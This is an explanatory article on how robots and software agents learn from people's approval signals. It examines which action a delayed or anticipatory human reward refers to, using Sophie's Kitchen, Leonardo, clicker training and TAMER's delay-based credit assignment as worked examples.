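# Which action a person's reward refers to when teaching a robot

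## What a person's reward may refer to

People can teach a robot by watching it work and signalling approval or disapproval with a button, a spoken word or a facial expression. The robot's program converts each signal into a number, which researchers call a human reward, and uses it to adjust what the robot does later. Disapproval counts as a negative reward. The teacher does not need to know how to program or be able to perform the task themselves. The method does not specify which part of the robot's behaviour each signal refers to.

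Suppose that a robot arm reaches for a cup, and the person beside it says "good" as the gripper closes. The word could refer to any of these:

- the last action, which is the closing of the gripper
- an earlier step, such as the turn of the wrist that lined the gripper up with the handle, or the whole reach from start to finish
- the action that the person expects next, which is the lift
- an improvement on how the arm usually behaves, if it knocked the cup over in most earlier attempts and this time did not.

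The target of a reward is the action or stretch of behaviour that the person meant to judge, and a wrong guess about it changes what the robot learns. If the person praises the turn of the wrist but the program credits the closing of the gripper, the arm may learn to close its gripper more readily where it is badly lined up. If the person is praising an improvement, the praise will probably stop once the grasp becomes routine. The rewards would then seem inconsistent to a program that treated each "good" as a fixed score for grasping, because a sound grasp would no longer earn anything.

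### How a learning robot ordinarily uses a reward

Most methods for learning from such signals come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and receives numbers that score them. The state is the robot's representation of its situation when it chooses an action. For the arm, the state might consist of its joint angles, the cup's position according to a camera, and whether the gripper is open. An action is something the robot can do in that state, and a time step is the interval during which one action runs before the robot chooses again. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

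Usually, a program computes the robot's reward, and no person sends it. The program uses a reward function that a designer wrote in advance. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) defines this function as the immediate number that the robot obtains for performing a given action in a given state. For example, the function might return 1 when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise. Because the program computes the number from the step just completed, it is clear which step the reward refers to.

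The robot does not simply pick the action with the highest immediate reward, since a dull step now may make a good one possible later. It tries to maximise a sum of the form

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the step after it, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward matters, and with γ at 1 a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. In between, the weight shrinks with every step. A robot that decides ten times a second with γ at 0.9 gives a reward one second away about 35 per cent of its face value, because 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.35.

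Credit assignment means deciding how much of a reward belongs to each action that might have earned it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this depends on how much each action helped cause the reward. If a robot receives a reward when it lifts a cup off the table, the algorithm estimates how much the reach, the turn of the wrist and the grasp each contributed by passing value back through the earlier steps.

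A person's signal raises a different question, about what the person was judging. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that an attentive trainer largely removes the question about causes, because the trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and respond shortly after seeing it. The signal then works as a direct label on recent behaviour. This is plausible when a robot is grasping a cup, but it holds only to the extent that trainers judge this way. Even when they do, the program still has to work out which behaviour the label refers to.

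In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone describe a human reward as a number with a time stamp, and point out that it always comes after the event it targets because people need time to react. Suppose a robot arm chooses an action ten times a second. It grasps a cup, and the person's "good" reaches the program half a second later. By then five more time steps have passed, and the arm is lifting the cup and has begun to tilt it. A program that treats "good" like an ordinary reward will credit the tilt. If this happens on every attempt, the arm will learn to spill the cup from praise that was meant for the grasp.

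### How late the signal comes

People's reaction times vary, partly with the difficulty of the judgment, so the program can't assume that every reward comes exactly half a second late and count back five steps. The psychologist William Hockley studied this variation in *Analysis of response time distributions in the study of cognitive processes* (1984), a page of which Knox and Stone reproduce in their 2009 paper. His participants looked for an item either in a display in front of them or in a set they had memorised, and Hockley examined the whole spread of their response times as well as the average.

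Average times rose with the number of items in both tasks, but the spread changed differently. Even the fastest responses slowed as items were added when people searched the display, whereas when they searched their memory, the fastest responses stayed about the same and the tail of slow ones lengthened. The reproduced histograms show one participant's correct "no" answers.

Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues collected a larger set of measurements, nearly 112,000 trials from 28 people, for *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?* (2011). They plotted response times for the easiest task, finding a red bar among green ones, on a one-second axis, and those for the hardest, finding a 2 among 5s drawn with the same strokes, on a six-second axis. When the 2 was present, the fastest responses began at about the same time however many items were on the screen, while the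 rest spread out as items were added.

The participants in these experiments knew when to look and what to look for, whereas a robot's trainer watches continuous movement and has to notice that something worth judging has happened. That should make the trainer slower. But a trainer who sees the grasp coming can have the word ready and say it on time, or early. Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds, and Palmer and colleagues discarded response times below the same limit. On that assumption, a person whose "good" begins just as the fingers touch the cup either predicted the touch or was responding to something before it.

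Suppose people respond between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The lower limit is the one just mentioned. The upper limit is only an assumption for this example, and Hockley's axis extends to 1.6 seconds. The event then lies in a window 0.6 seconds long. A robot that decides 10 times a second completes about 6 steps in that window, and one that decides 50 times a second completes about 30. The step just completed is outside the window because it falls within the last 0.2 seconds. Under these assumptions, the ordinary rule of reinforcement learning assigns the reward to a step that the person could not yet have reacted to.

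The number of possible targets grows if the person may have meant several steps together. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that feedback can refer to one state or to an entire sequence. A window of n consecutive steps contains n(n + 1)/2 unbroken runs, counting each single step as a run. Six steps give 21 possible targets and thirty give 465, not counting sequences that began before the window.

This problem is mostly absent with slower robots. From their own experience and the response-time studies, Knox and Stone concluded that a trainer can label a particular action when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps a second. They had not studied where the threshold lies. A designer can slow down a simulation, though this may change the task, and slowing a helicopter in flight may be impossible. For fast robots, one remedy is to spread each reward over recent steps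 according to how likely the trainer is to have responded after each delay.

### The animal trainer's clicker

Animal trainers had faced the same difficulty long before, and they dealt with it by changing how they signaled the reward. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described using a clicker in a 1951 article in *Scientific American*. A treat takes time to deliver, and the dog does several other things before it gets the treat. So the trainer first pairs a short click with a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone excites the dog. After that, the click can mark the moment the dog does something right, and the treat can come later. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer clicks at the slightest turn of the head to the right, then only when the body starts to turn, and so on until the dog completes the circle and gets the treat.

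Two groups applied the method to artificial dogs. In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) used it to teach unusual behaviours and sequences of actions to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, Blumberg, Downie and colleagues (2002) combined reinforcement learning with ideas from animal training for animated characters, including a simulated dog that learned sequences of actions and linked them to spoken cues.

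Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, describes the AIBO method in detail. The spoken word "good" replaced the click because it is quick to say and easy to detect, and the word "Bravo" or a pat on the head replaced the treat. After "good", the robot tried behaviours close to the one it had just shown. After "Bravo" or a pat, it stored the behaviour, or sequence of behaviours, that had prompted the signal. The trainer could thus tell the robot whether it was getting closer to the desired behaviour or had already performed it, which is not possible with a single reward signal.

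This worked with behaviours that were already divided into units. AIBO had a large repertoire of programmed actions, such as sitting, standing and kicking, so a "good" could refer to only a few things, whereas one said to a robot arm that issues fifty motor commands a second could refer to many. Knox and Stone also objected that neither group had measured its robot or character against an explicit standard of performance, and that it was unclear whether the methods would work on more complex tasks. Even for animals, there is less controlled evidence than the popularity of clickers suggests. Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, searched for studies that compared clicker training with a control group and found five.

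### Detecting a signal and inferring its intention

Even a perfectly timed click would show only when the person approved, not what the approval was for. Broekens (2011), in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, distinguishes the form of a signal from its intention. Form covers what counts as a signal and how the person conveys it. A robot may read smiles as rewards and frowns as punishments, or, like the museum guide Minerva, learn from the number of people present. It also has to work out whether a smile was meant for it. Intention is what the signal means in relation to the robot's past and future behaviour, and a system can misread it even when it gets the form right every time.

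Broekens uses the person's intention to distinguish pure feedback, which judges what the robot has done, from anticipatory feedback and from signals that direct the robot's attention. Because people mix these, he holds that a program cannot simply equate human feedback with the reward of reinforcement learning. He defines feedback as information given after the fact and guidance as information given before it. Smiling once the robot has turned towards the food is feedback, and proposing the turn beforehand is guidance. The line is hard to keep because people also give anticipatory feedback, which looks like feedback but works as guidance.

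The choice of algorithm determines what a person's reward refers to, whether or not the designer intended it. Drawing on earlier work by Knox and Stone, Broekens lists three ways to use the number a person gives as a reward. A program can add it to the environment's reward, so that it scores the step like any other reward. It can treat the number as an estimate of the step's value, which is the total reward expected from there on. Or it can add the number to a value the robot learns by other means. Broekens points out that the second and third uses make the signal partly a statement about the future. The same "good", with the same time stamp, therefore means "that step was right" in one program and "things will go well from here" in another. He considered it unclear which use was best.

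In his example, a cleaning robot has just broken a vase and the user is angry. The robot correctly recognises the anger as feedback on its behaviour, but it must still work out which behaviour the anger concerns. It may be the last swing of the arm, the decision to clean so close to the shelf, or the speed at which the robot has been moving all morning. If the robot attributes the anger only to the swing, it will keep working at the same speed beside other vases.

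Trainers may also expect more as the robot improves, so that an action that earned praise early on later earns none. Knox and Stone thought this likely but had not tested it experimentally. If they are right, the reward depends on what the robot usually does as well as on the action being judged, and even accurately matching rewards to actions by time would not account for that.

Anticipatory signals pose a different problem because they concern an action the robot has not yet taken. A 2006 study with a simulated kitchen found that people do send such signals. A robot that can assign rewards only to past actions will credit them to the wrong action. Broekens suggests letting an anticipatory signal influence which action the robot selects next.

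## Sophie's Kitchen and rewards for actions not yet taken

Sophie's Kitchen was a computer game in which players trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) used the game to test whether people give rewards as a reward function does, to score what has just happened. Designers of trainable robots and game characters had assumed this without checking. Sophie took one action at a time, and the program waited briefly after each one for the player to respond, so reaction time was a much smaller problem than it is with a fast robot arm. Most of the doubt about what a reward referred to came from what the players wanted to communicate.

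### The game and its learning rule

Sophie's kitchen has a shelf, a table and an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and tray start on the shelf. Sophie can walk to the next location on the left or right, pick up an object, put down the object it is holding, or use that object on another one. To bake the cake, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's MIT doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists one correct sequence of 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which end the attempt and return everything to the shelf.

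The state consists of Sophie's location, the location of each object, and what the bowl and tray contain. This gives about 10,000 states, with between two and seven actions available in each. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning that stores a value for every action in every state. The value estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes the action there and then acts as well as it knows how. After each action, the program revises one value:

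Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state in which Sophie acted, a is the action, r is the reward, and s′ is the resulting state. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action available in the new state. Thomaz and her colleagues set the learning rate α at 0.3 and the discount factor γ at 0.75, so each update moved the stored value 30 per cent of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and three quarters of the highest value in the new state. Sophie chose each action at random from those with the highest or nearly the highest values.

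The player gave rewards by dragging the mouse, up for approval (a green bar) or down for disapproval (a red bar). The length of the bar set the size of the reward, which ranged from −1 to 1. The program also gave −1 for a disaster, a positive reward for a finished cake, and −0.04 in every non-goal state, to encourage short solutions.

Players could also attach a reward to an object by starting the drag on it. The researchers included this option to find out whether people preferred to comment on particular things in the kitchen. The choice of object had no effect on learning, because the program recorded it but treated every reward as a judgment of Sophie's last action.

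### Which objects people rewarded

Eighteen people from the campus community played the game. They rated their experience with machine learning at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they probably knew more about it than most people who might one day teach a household robot. They were told they could only send Sophie feedback and could not tell it what to do. They trained Sophie until they believed it could bake the cake alone, and all but one succeeded.

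If players used object rewards to judge past actions, most of those rewards should have gone to the object Sophie had just used. For 8 of the 18 players, fewer than half did. Thomaz and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 players had rewarded an empty bowl or tray while Sophie was facing the shelf it sat on. The game begins with the bowl empty on the shelf, and Sophie has achieved nothing with it yet, so the researchers concluded that such a reward could only be guidance for what came next. In interviews, many players confirmed that they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should or should not use next. Others said they had not understood what these rewards meant to Sophie.

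The argument is stronger for the bowl than for the tray. In the 28-action sequence that Thomaz gives, Sophie takes the bowl from the shelf with the first action, but the tray stays there, empty, until the twentieth. Sophie walks back to the shelf four times before then. A player who wanted to praise one of those returns but happened to start the drag on the tray would have left the same record as a player who meant "take the tray now". A player might also have praised Sophie for putting back a bowl that it had picked up at the wrong moment. Given what people said in the interviews, these cases probably don't account for all 15 players, but they mean guidance was not the only possible reading.

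The interface probably encouraged people to reward actions Sophie had not yet taken. Clicking on an object is a form of pointing, and the instructions described it with the phrase "this is what I'm talking about", which could refer to the past or the future. Players also had no other way to direct Sophie. But they tried to guide her even though the instructions called the messages feedback and ruled out commands. The study is good evidence that people will send anticipatory rewards when they can attach a reward to an object. It provides little evidence about how many of the ordinary rewards were also meant for future actions, because nothing in those rewards showed what they referred to.

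Players changed how they used rewards as they watched Sophie. Many tried object rewards early but had largely dropped them by the last quarter of the session, and several explained, correctly, that these "did not seem to be working". Players sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving rewards. The researchers' explanation was that players came to see that rewards were helping even though Sophie showed no immediate reaction. If so, what a person means by a reward depends partly on what they think the robot does with it, and this can change within half an hour.

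### What the program learned from an early reward

The update rule determines how an anticipatory reward affects Sophie. Suppose Sophie has wandered to the table empty-handed and now walks back to the shelf, which holds all five objects. Every stored value is still 0. The player starts a drag on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "pick up the bowl".

The last completed action is the walk, so the program revises the value of walking from the table to the shelf:

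0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The value of picking up the bowl stays at 0, as do the values of the six other actions available at the shelf. Sophie therefore has a one-in-seven chance of doing what the player asked. (This leaves out the standing penalty of 0.04. Adding it to the player's reward would give 0.288 instead of 0.3.)

The mistake can also spread to other actions. If Sophie now happens to walk away to the table again, and the player sends nothing, the program updates the value of leaving the shelf:

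0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675

Leaving the shelf now has a higher value for Sophie than picking up the bowl, because it leads to a place where walking back to the shelf once earned praise. The player wanted Sophie to pick up the bowl, but the praise has made her slightly more likely to walk back and forth.

Later rewards can correct this. Once Sophie picks up the bowl by chance and the player praises it, the value of picking it up rises to 0.3, and further praise raises it more. Almost all the players taught Sophie the task, so anticipatory rewards evidently slowed learning without preventing it. They could also overwrite correct feedback, because the program kept only the second of two rewards sent in the same cycle. A player who sent −1 for a bad move and then, in the same cycle, +1 for the object Sophie should take next would have rewarded the bad move.

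### A separate message for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a second paper entitled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, changed the game so that people could send the two kinds of message separately. The left mouse button still sent rewards, but players could no longer attach these to an object. The right button drew a yellow square around an object, and the instructions explained the square as "Pay attention to this!" Each cycle then ran as follows:

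1. The program waited 1.5 seconds for guidance.
2. If the player had marked an object, Sophie picked at random among the available actions that involved it. Otherwise it chose by value, as before.
3. Sophie carried out the action, and the player had a moment to send a reward.
4. The program used that reward to update the value of the action, with the same rule as before.

Guidance affected only the choice of the next action and did not change any stored value. In the example, Sophie walks to the shelf and the player marks the bowl. Only one of the seven available actions involves the bowl, so Sophie picks it up. The player sends +1, and the value of picking up the bowl rises to 0.3. Walking to the shelf gains value only when Sophie does it again. It then gains 0.0675, because it leads to a place where picking up the bowl has value.

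A single expert carried out the first evaluation, and that expert was Thomaz herself. She trained 20 agents, meaning 20 fresh copies of Sophie, ten with guidance and ten without. She used a reduced version of the task that left out the spoon and the stirring. In both conditions she sent one positive or negative reward after every action, and in the guided condition she also marked the right object at every opportunity. Thomaz reports these averages:

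| One expert, 20 agents | Without guidance | With guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 6.4 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 151.5 | 92.6 | 39% |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 48% |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 4.2 | 2.3 | 45% |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 40% |

For the second evaluation, 11 people who were not experts trained Sophie with both buttons. The researchers compared their game records with those of 17 people who had only been able to send rewards. This time Sophie had to learn the full task:

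| Non-experts, 28 people | Without guidance | With guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 18.7 | 11.0 | 41% |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% |

Thomaz also measured what share of the time Sophie was in useful states. She counted a state as useful if it lay on a route to the finished cake that never doubled back and was at most 25 per cent longer than the shortest route. Guided players kept Sophie in such states 72 per cent of the time, and the others 60 per cent. All the differences in both evaluations had p-values of 0.01 or less in one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction.

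### How much of the gain came from clearer rewards

These results show that guidance made Sophie learn faster, but there are two possible reasons. Players who had a button for requests may have stopped sending requests as rewards, which would have made the stored values more accurate. Guidance also narrowed Sophie's choice of actions. With everything on the shelf and Sophie standing in front of it, marking the bowl reduced seven possible actions to one. That would prevent many aimless actions even if players had used every reward to judge the last action correctly.

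The expert evaluation suggests that the narrowing matters a great deal. Thomaz rewarded each action after Sophie had taken it, both with and without guidance, so the new button should have had no anticipatory rewards to remove. Guidance still cut the number of actions by 39 per cent. The non-experts' reduction was larger, at 55 per cent, and some of the extra may have come from clearer rewards. But the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of removing ambiguity, because the expert had an easier task and near-perfect technique, while the unguided non-experts needed more than 800 actions and had far more room to improve.

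The two groups of non-experts also may not have been comparable. Thomaz describes random assignment for her later online studies but not for this one. She writes that she recruited additional people to play with guidance, which suggests that the groups played at different times. Seventeen people had taught Sophie successfully in the first study. If they made up the unguided group, they had also been using object rewards, which confused the program and had no separate effect. The guided players would have differed from them in their instructions and the pace of the game as well as in guidance. With only 11 and 17 people in the groups, chance differences in skill could also have affected the results.

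Players decided when Sophie was ready. Those who could steer Sophie may have felt confident and stopped sooner, which would lower the total number of actions. However, the number of failures before the first successful cake does not depend on when players stopped, and it fell by 41 per cent, so early stopping is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

A cleaner experiment would give some players a guidance button that the program records and then ignores. If their rewards became more accurate and Sophie learned faster, the improvement could not have come from narrowing Sophie's choice of actions. But people might stop using a button that does nothing, as they did with object rewards in the first study.

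The uncertainty about the cause may not matter much to a robot designer, since both effects help, but it matters more when the robot's actions aren't tied to particular objects. In this kitchen, marking the bowl is close to giving a command. For a robot arm that sends fifty motor commands a second, marking a cup would rule out very few of them, so most of the benefit would have to come from keeping requests out of the rewards.

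### Showing people what the robot is considering

Players need to be able to tell what Sophie is about to do if they are to give useful guidance at the right moment. Researchers use the word transparency for how well a person can see what a robot perceives, is doing and is about to do. In a later version of the game, before acting, Sophie gazed for one second at the object involved in each action whose value was the highest or close to it. The number of glances showed the player how many actions the program rated about equally, with a single glance meaning that one action was clearly rated best.

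Thomaz put this version online, with a shorter task that left out the bowl and spoon, and collected data from more than 75 people. She assigned players at random to different versions of the game. To test the effect of gaze, she compared players who could give guidance but not see Sophie's gaze with players who could do both. At most five actions were available at any time, so she counted Sophie as uncertain when three or more were about equally good, and as fairly certain when three or fewer were. Players who couldn't see Sophie's gaze gave 36 per cent of their guidance when she was uncertain and 85 per cent when she was fairly certain. For players who could see it, the shares were 48 and 79 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because moments with exactly three such actions counted in both categories.

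Thomaz concluded that people matched their guidance more closely to what Sophie needed. The change is in the direction she predicted, but it may have a simpler explanation. In the gaze version, each extra candidate added a second of gazing, so players had more time to send guidance when Sophie was uncertain. In the other version, the wait was always the same length. The statistical evidence is also thin, because the rise from 36 to 48 per cent had a p-value of 0.027 in a one-tailed test, which would be about 0.054 in a two-tailed test. The comparison also did not test whether the change in when people sent guidance made Sophie learn faster.

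A second experiment used Leonardo, a physical humanoid robot with an expressive face. People used speech and pointing to teach it the names of three coloured buttons and then have it switch them all on. With nine people, Leonardo nodded, followed their gestures with its eyes and looked confused when it had not understood. With another nine, it moved only as the task required and answered direct questions with a nod or a shake of the head. The first group finished in 105 seconds on average and the second in 176, but times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). In sessions with at most one misunderstanding, the two groups took about equally long. In sessions with two or more, the average was 112 seconds with the expressive robot and 293 with the other. This suggests that visible reactions help mainly when something has gone wrong, because people notice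 the mistake before it causes another one.

When a robot shows people what it intends to do, a program can also accept their messages about future actions as rewards and credit them to the intended action, rather than keeping them out of the reward. Researchers later tried this with the humanoid robot Nexi in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*.

### What a negative reward asks for

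In the first study, an average of 69.8 per cent of a player's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first supposed that this was because Sophie improved, but most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some told the interviewer they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, or they may have stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie seemed to ignore them. The researchers planned a version with a separate button for encouragement, and when people later had such a button, they used the reward less for that purpose. Later experiments on discounting showed that too much praise can trap a robot in loops.

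Thomaz proposed that positive and negative rewards also differ in meaning. Praise means that the robot's last action was good, while criticism means that it was bad and often also that the robot should correct the present situation. A person who says "no" as Sophie picks up the spoon presumably wants Sophie to choose differently next time, but also wants the spoon back on the shelf now. Thomaz calls this an intuition. In the first study, people used positive and negative rewards unequally, which is compatible with her proposal but does not establish what anyone meant by a negative reward.

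She built the idea into the game by adding an undo response. When a player sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie immediately reversed its last action if it could. It put down what it had picked up, picked up what it had put down, or walked back to where it had come from. It could not undo using one object on another; for example, it could not take the eggs back out of the flour. The program also lowered the value of the criticised action, as it had before.

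Thomaz tested the undo response online with 97 people, some playing the original version and others the new one. The average number of failed attempts fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and failures before the first success fell from 6.4 to 3.9. Sophie reached its first success after 165 actions on average, compared with 209 in the original version. The total number of actions fell from 256 to 224, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

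Random assignment makes this comparison sounder than the one between guided and unguided players, but it doesn't show whether people meant "go back" when they sent a negative reward. Reversing a bad move is often useful whatever the person meant. Suppose Sophie picks up the spoon in the original game and the player sends −1. The value of picking up the spoon falls to −0.3, but Sophie is still holding it and might next carry it to the oven and put it in, which is a disaster. In the undo version, Sophie puts the spoon back and chooses again at the shelf, where taking the spoon now has a lower value than the alternatives. Sophie would fail less often in the undo version even if the player meant only to judge the last action.

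The undo response also changes what happens to warnings. If Sophie carries the eggs to the oven and the player sends −1 to mean "don't put them in", the program applies the −1 to the walk, which isn't quite what the player was objecting to. Sophie still turns round, so the eggs don't go in the oven. At the shelf, the same rule can do harm. If Sophie has correctly walked there to fetch the flour, the player may fear that it will take the spoon and send −1 as a warning. Sophie will then walk away from the shelf, and the program will lower the value of having gone there. Such warnings are a realistic possibility, because some players in the first study said they had used object rewards to mark things Sophie should leave alone.

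Leonardo responded to criticism differently. When it had demonstrated a task and the person said "not quite", it stayed where it was and waited for the person to lead it through the remaining steps. It then stored the corrected sequence as a new example. This suits an unfinished task, such as when the robot has switched on only two of three buttons, whereas Sophie's response suits a step the robot should not have taken. Thomaz expected a robot to need both responses. It would then have to work out from the situation which one the person wanted, because a plain −1 is the same in either case.

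## TAMER and the sharing of one reward among recent actions

The program behind Sophie paused after every action, so it could always attach a reward to one finished action. A robot arm in motion usually can't pause like that. In 2008, Knox and Stone presented a training method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). An agent is any program that chooses actions, with or without a body. In 2009, they extended TAMER to tasks in which several actions go by before a person can respond. When a reward arrives, TAMER divides it among the recent actions according to how likely it is that the person was judging each one.

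### Predicting the person's reward

Unlike Sophie's program, TAMER uses only the rewards that come from the person. It learns a function, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the reward the trainer will give for action a in state s, and it chooses actions by these predictions. When the steps are slow enough for the trainer to judge each one separately, TAMER repeats this cycle:

1. It adds up the rewards that the trainer has sent since the last step. Call the total h.
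2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the reward it predicted for the step just completed, and adjusts Ĥ to make the difference smaller.
3. It observes the new state, predicts the reward for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

If the program stores a separate number for every action in every state, the adjustment is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This is Sophie's learning rule with the discount factor γ set to 0. Knox and Stone left out later rewards because they assumed that the trainer's reward already reflects an action's consequences, which they later tested. As a result, a misplaced reward doesn't spread to the actions leading up to it, whereas it could with Sophie.

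Knox and Stone's own programs predicted the reward from a weighted sum of features of the state and action, instead of storing a separate number for each state-action pair. Feedback in one state therefore also changed the predictions for similar states.

TAMER doesn't adjust its predictions when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped. It also doesn't explore by choosing actions at random. Knox and Stone found that it was usually enough to take the action with the highest predicted reward, because a trainer who keeps criticising an unwanted action will eventually push its prediction below that of another action, which the program then tries. This works even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would.

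### Dividing a reward among several steps

For fast steps, TAMER needs an assumed delay distribution f(x), where x is the time between the event that the person is judging and the arrival of the reward. If a step began b seconds before the reward arrived and ended e seconds before it, the step's credit is the area under f between those two times:

credit = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx

A step's credit is the probability that the person was judging that step, assuming they were judging exactly one. The credits of all recent steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone accepted that people would sometimes have more than one step in mind, but expected this to do little harm because neighbouring steps share the credit anyway. They always set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, in line with the response-time data.

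In one experiment, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely and that no others occurred. The height of f is then 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, and a step's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent inside that window. Suppose a robot arm chooses an action every 0.15 seconds. It lowers its wrist, pushes the cup by mistake, opens its gripper and backs away. Just as the last step ends, the program receives a "no" that the person meant for the push.

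| Step, newest first | Time before the reward | Credit | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing away | 0 to 0.15 s | 0 | 0 |
| Opening the gripper | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Pushing the cup | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 | −0.0375 |
| Lowering the wrist | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 | −0.0375 |

The last column comes from TAMER's rule for fast steps. The program multiplies its prediction for each step by that step's credit and adds up the results. It subtracts this sum from the reward to get the error, then changes each prediction by α × error × credit, where α is the learning rate. Here every prediction starts at 0 and the reward is −1, so the error is −1. The table uses an α of 0.1 to keep the numbers readable, though Knox and Stone used 0.01 or less.

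The harmless steps immediately before and after the push together receive 62.5 per cent of the blame. Lowering the wrist receives exactly as much blame as the push. A program that credited only the latest step would have done worse, because it would have put all the blame on backing away.

### How further feedback can separate the steps

More feedback can separate the predictions for these steps if the push occurs alongside different steps. Suppose the arm later turns its wrist, pushes the cup again and closes its gripper, and the person says "no" with the same timing. The program's credit-weighted prediction is now −0.014, so the error is −0.986, and the prediction for the push falls by another 0.037 to about −0.074. The prediction for lowering the wrist stays at −0.0375. If the arm then lowers its wrist during an attempt that goes well, and that step gets a credit of 0.375 from the person's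 +1, its prediction rises by 0.038, almost back to zero.

For this to happen, the arm has to lower its wrist in that state again, and it may not do so for some time. TAMER chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so if wrongly assigned blame has slightly lowered an action's prediction, TAMER may not choose that action again until criticism has pushed the alternatives lower still. Praise for the action itself or in similar states can raise its prediction again, but silence does not.

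If the same steps always follow one another, differences in the person's timing still help. Suppose the person's delays really are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. An early "no" gives some of the credit to the steps before the push, and a late one gives some to the steps after it, but the push always gets a share. Over many rewards, the push gets an average of about 33 per cent of the credit, the steps just before and after it about 23 per cent each, and the next step on either side about 9 per cent. If each adjustment is small, the prediction for the push falls fastest.

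This works only if the assumed delays are roughly right. If the person takes between 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, the push gets about 2 per cent of the credit on average. The largest share, about 31 per cent, goes to the third step after it. More feedback would then make the wrong action stand out more clearly.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

In the 2009 experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Each action was the final placement of a falling piece, and actions came less than once a second, so the program did not need to divide each reward among several actions. Knox and Stone removed most of the remaining doubt about timing by asking trainers to wait until a placement was complete before judging it. Trainers could do this while the next piece was falling.

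The instructions also suggested using rewards for more than judging single moves. Trainers who disliked a pattern in the agent's play could criticise "anything related to that pattern". If the agent was not doing what they wanted, they could criticise it more often until the desired move appeared, then reward that move heavily. A −1 could therefore refer to a tendency or express impatience with the agent, but the program recorded it as a judgment of one placement.

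By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. An earlier reinforcement-learning method cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The best of the earlier programs, which used a genetic algorithm, cleared 586,103 lines a game, but it needed 3,000 games to reach that level and had learned nothing by game 500. These figures are old, but they show how quickly a program of that time could learn when each reward had a clear target.

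Knox and Stone divided each reward among recent actions in the Mountain Car experiment. A simulated car starts in a valley between two hills and has to go back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of the right-hand hill. About every 150 milliseconds, it accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither. Nineteen people trained the car, and the program assumed that a reward came between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the action it referred to, with all delays in that range equally likely. Each person trained three agents for 20 episodes each, where an episode was one trip to the goal. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice.

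The TAMER agents were compared with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning method that learned from a computed penalty of −1 per step. One version of Sarsa(λ) was tuned to do well over 3 episodes and another over 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the 3-episode version. They also beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. The agents of the five best trainers outperformed both versions throughout, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer-science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

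These results show that people could train the car when steps were too fast to judge one by one. They don't show how much the credit formula contributed, because TAMER and Sarsa(λ) differ in much more than their treatment of delay. Knox and Stone did not run a version of TAMER that gave each reward entirely to the latest step, or one with a different delay distribution. Errors in assigning credit also matter less in Mountain Car, because a good driver accelerates in one direction for many steps before switching, so neighboring steps usually contain the same action in nearly the same state. A reward assigned two or three steps late will still mostly teach the car the right action, except near a switch.

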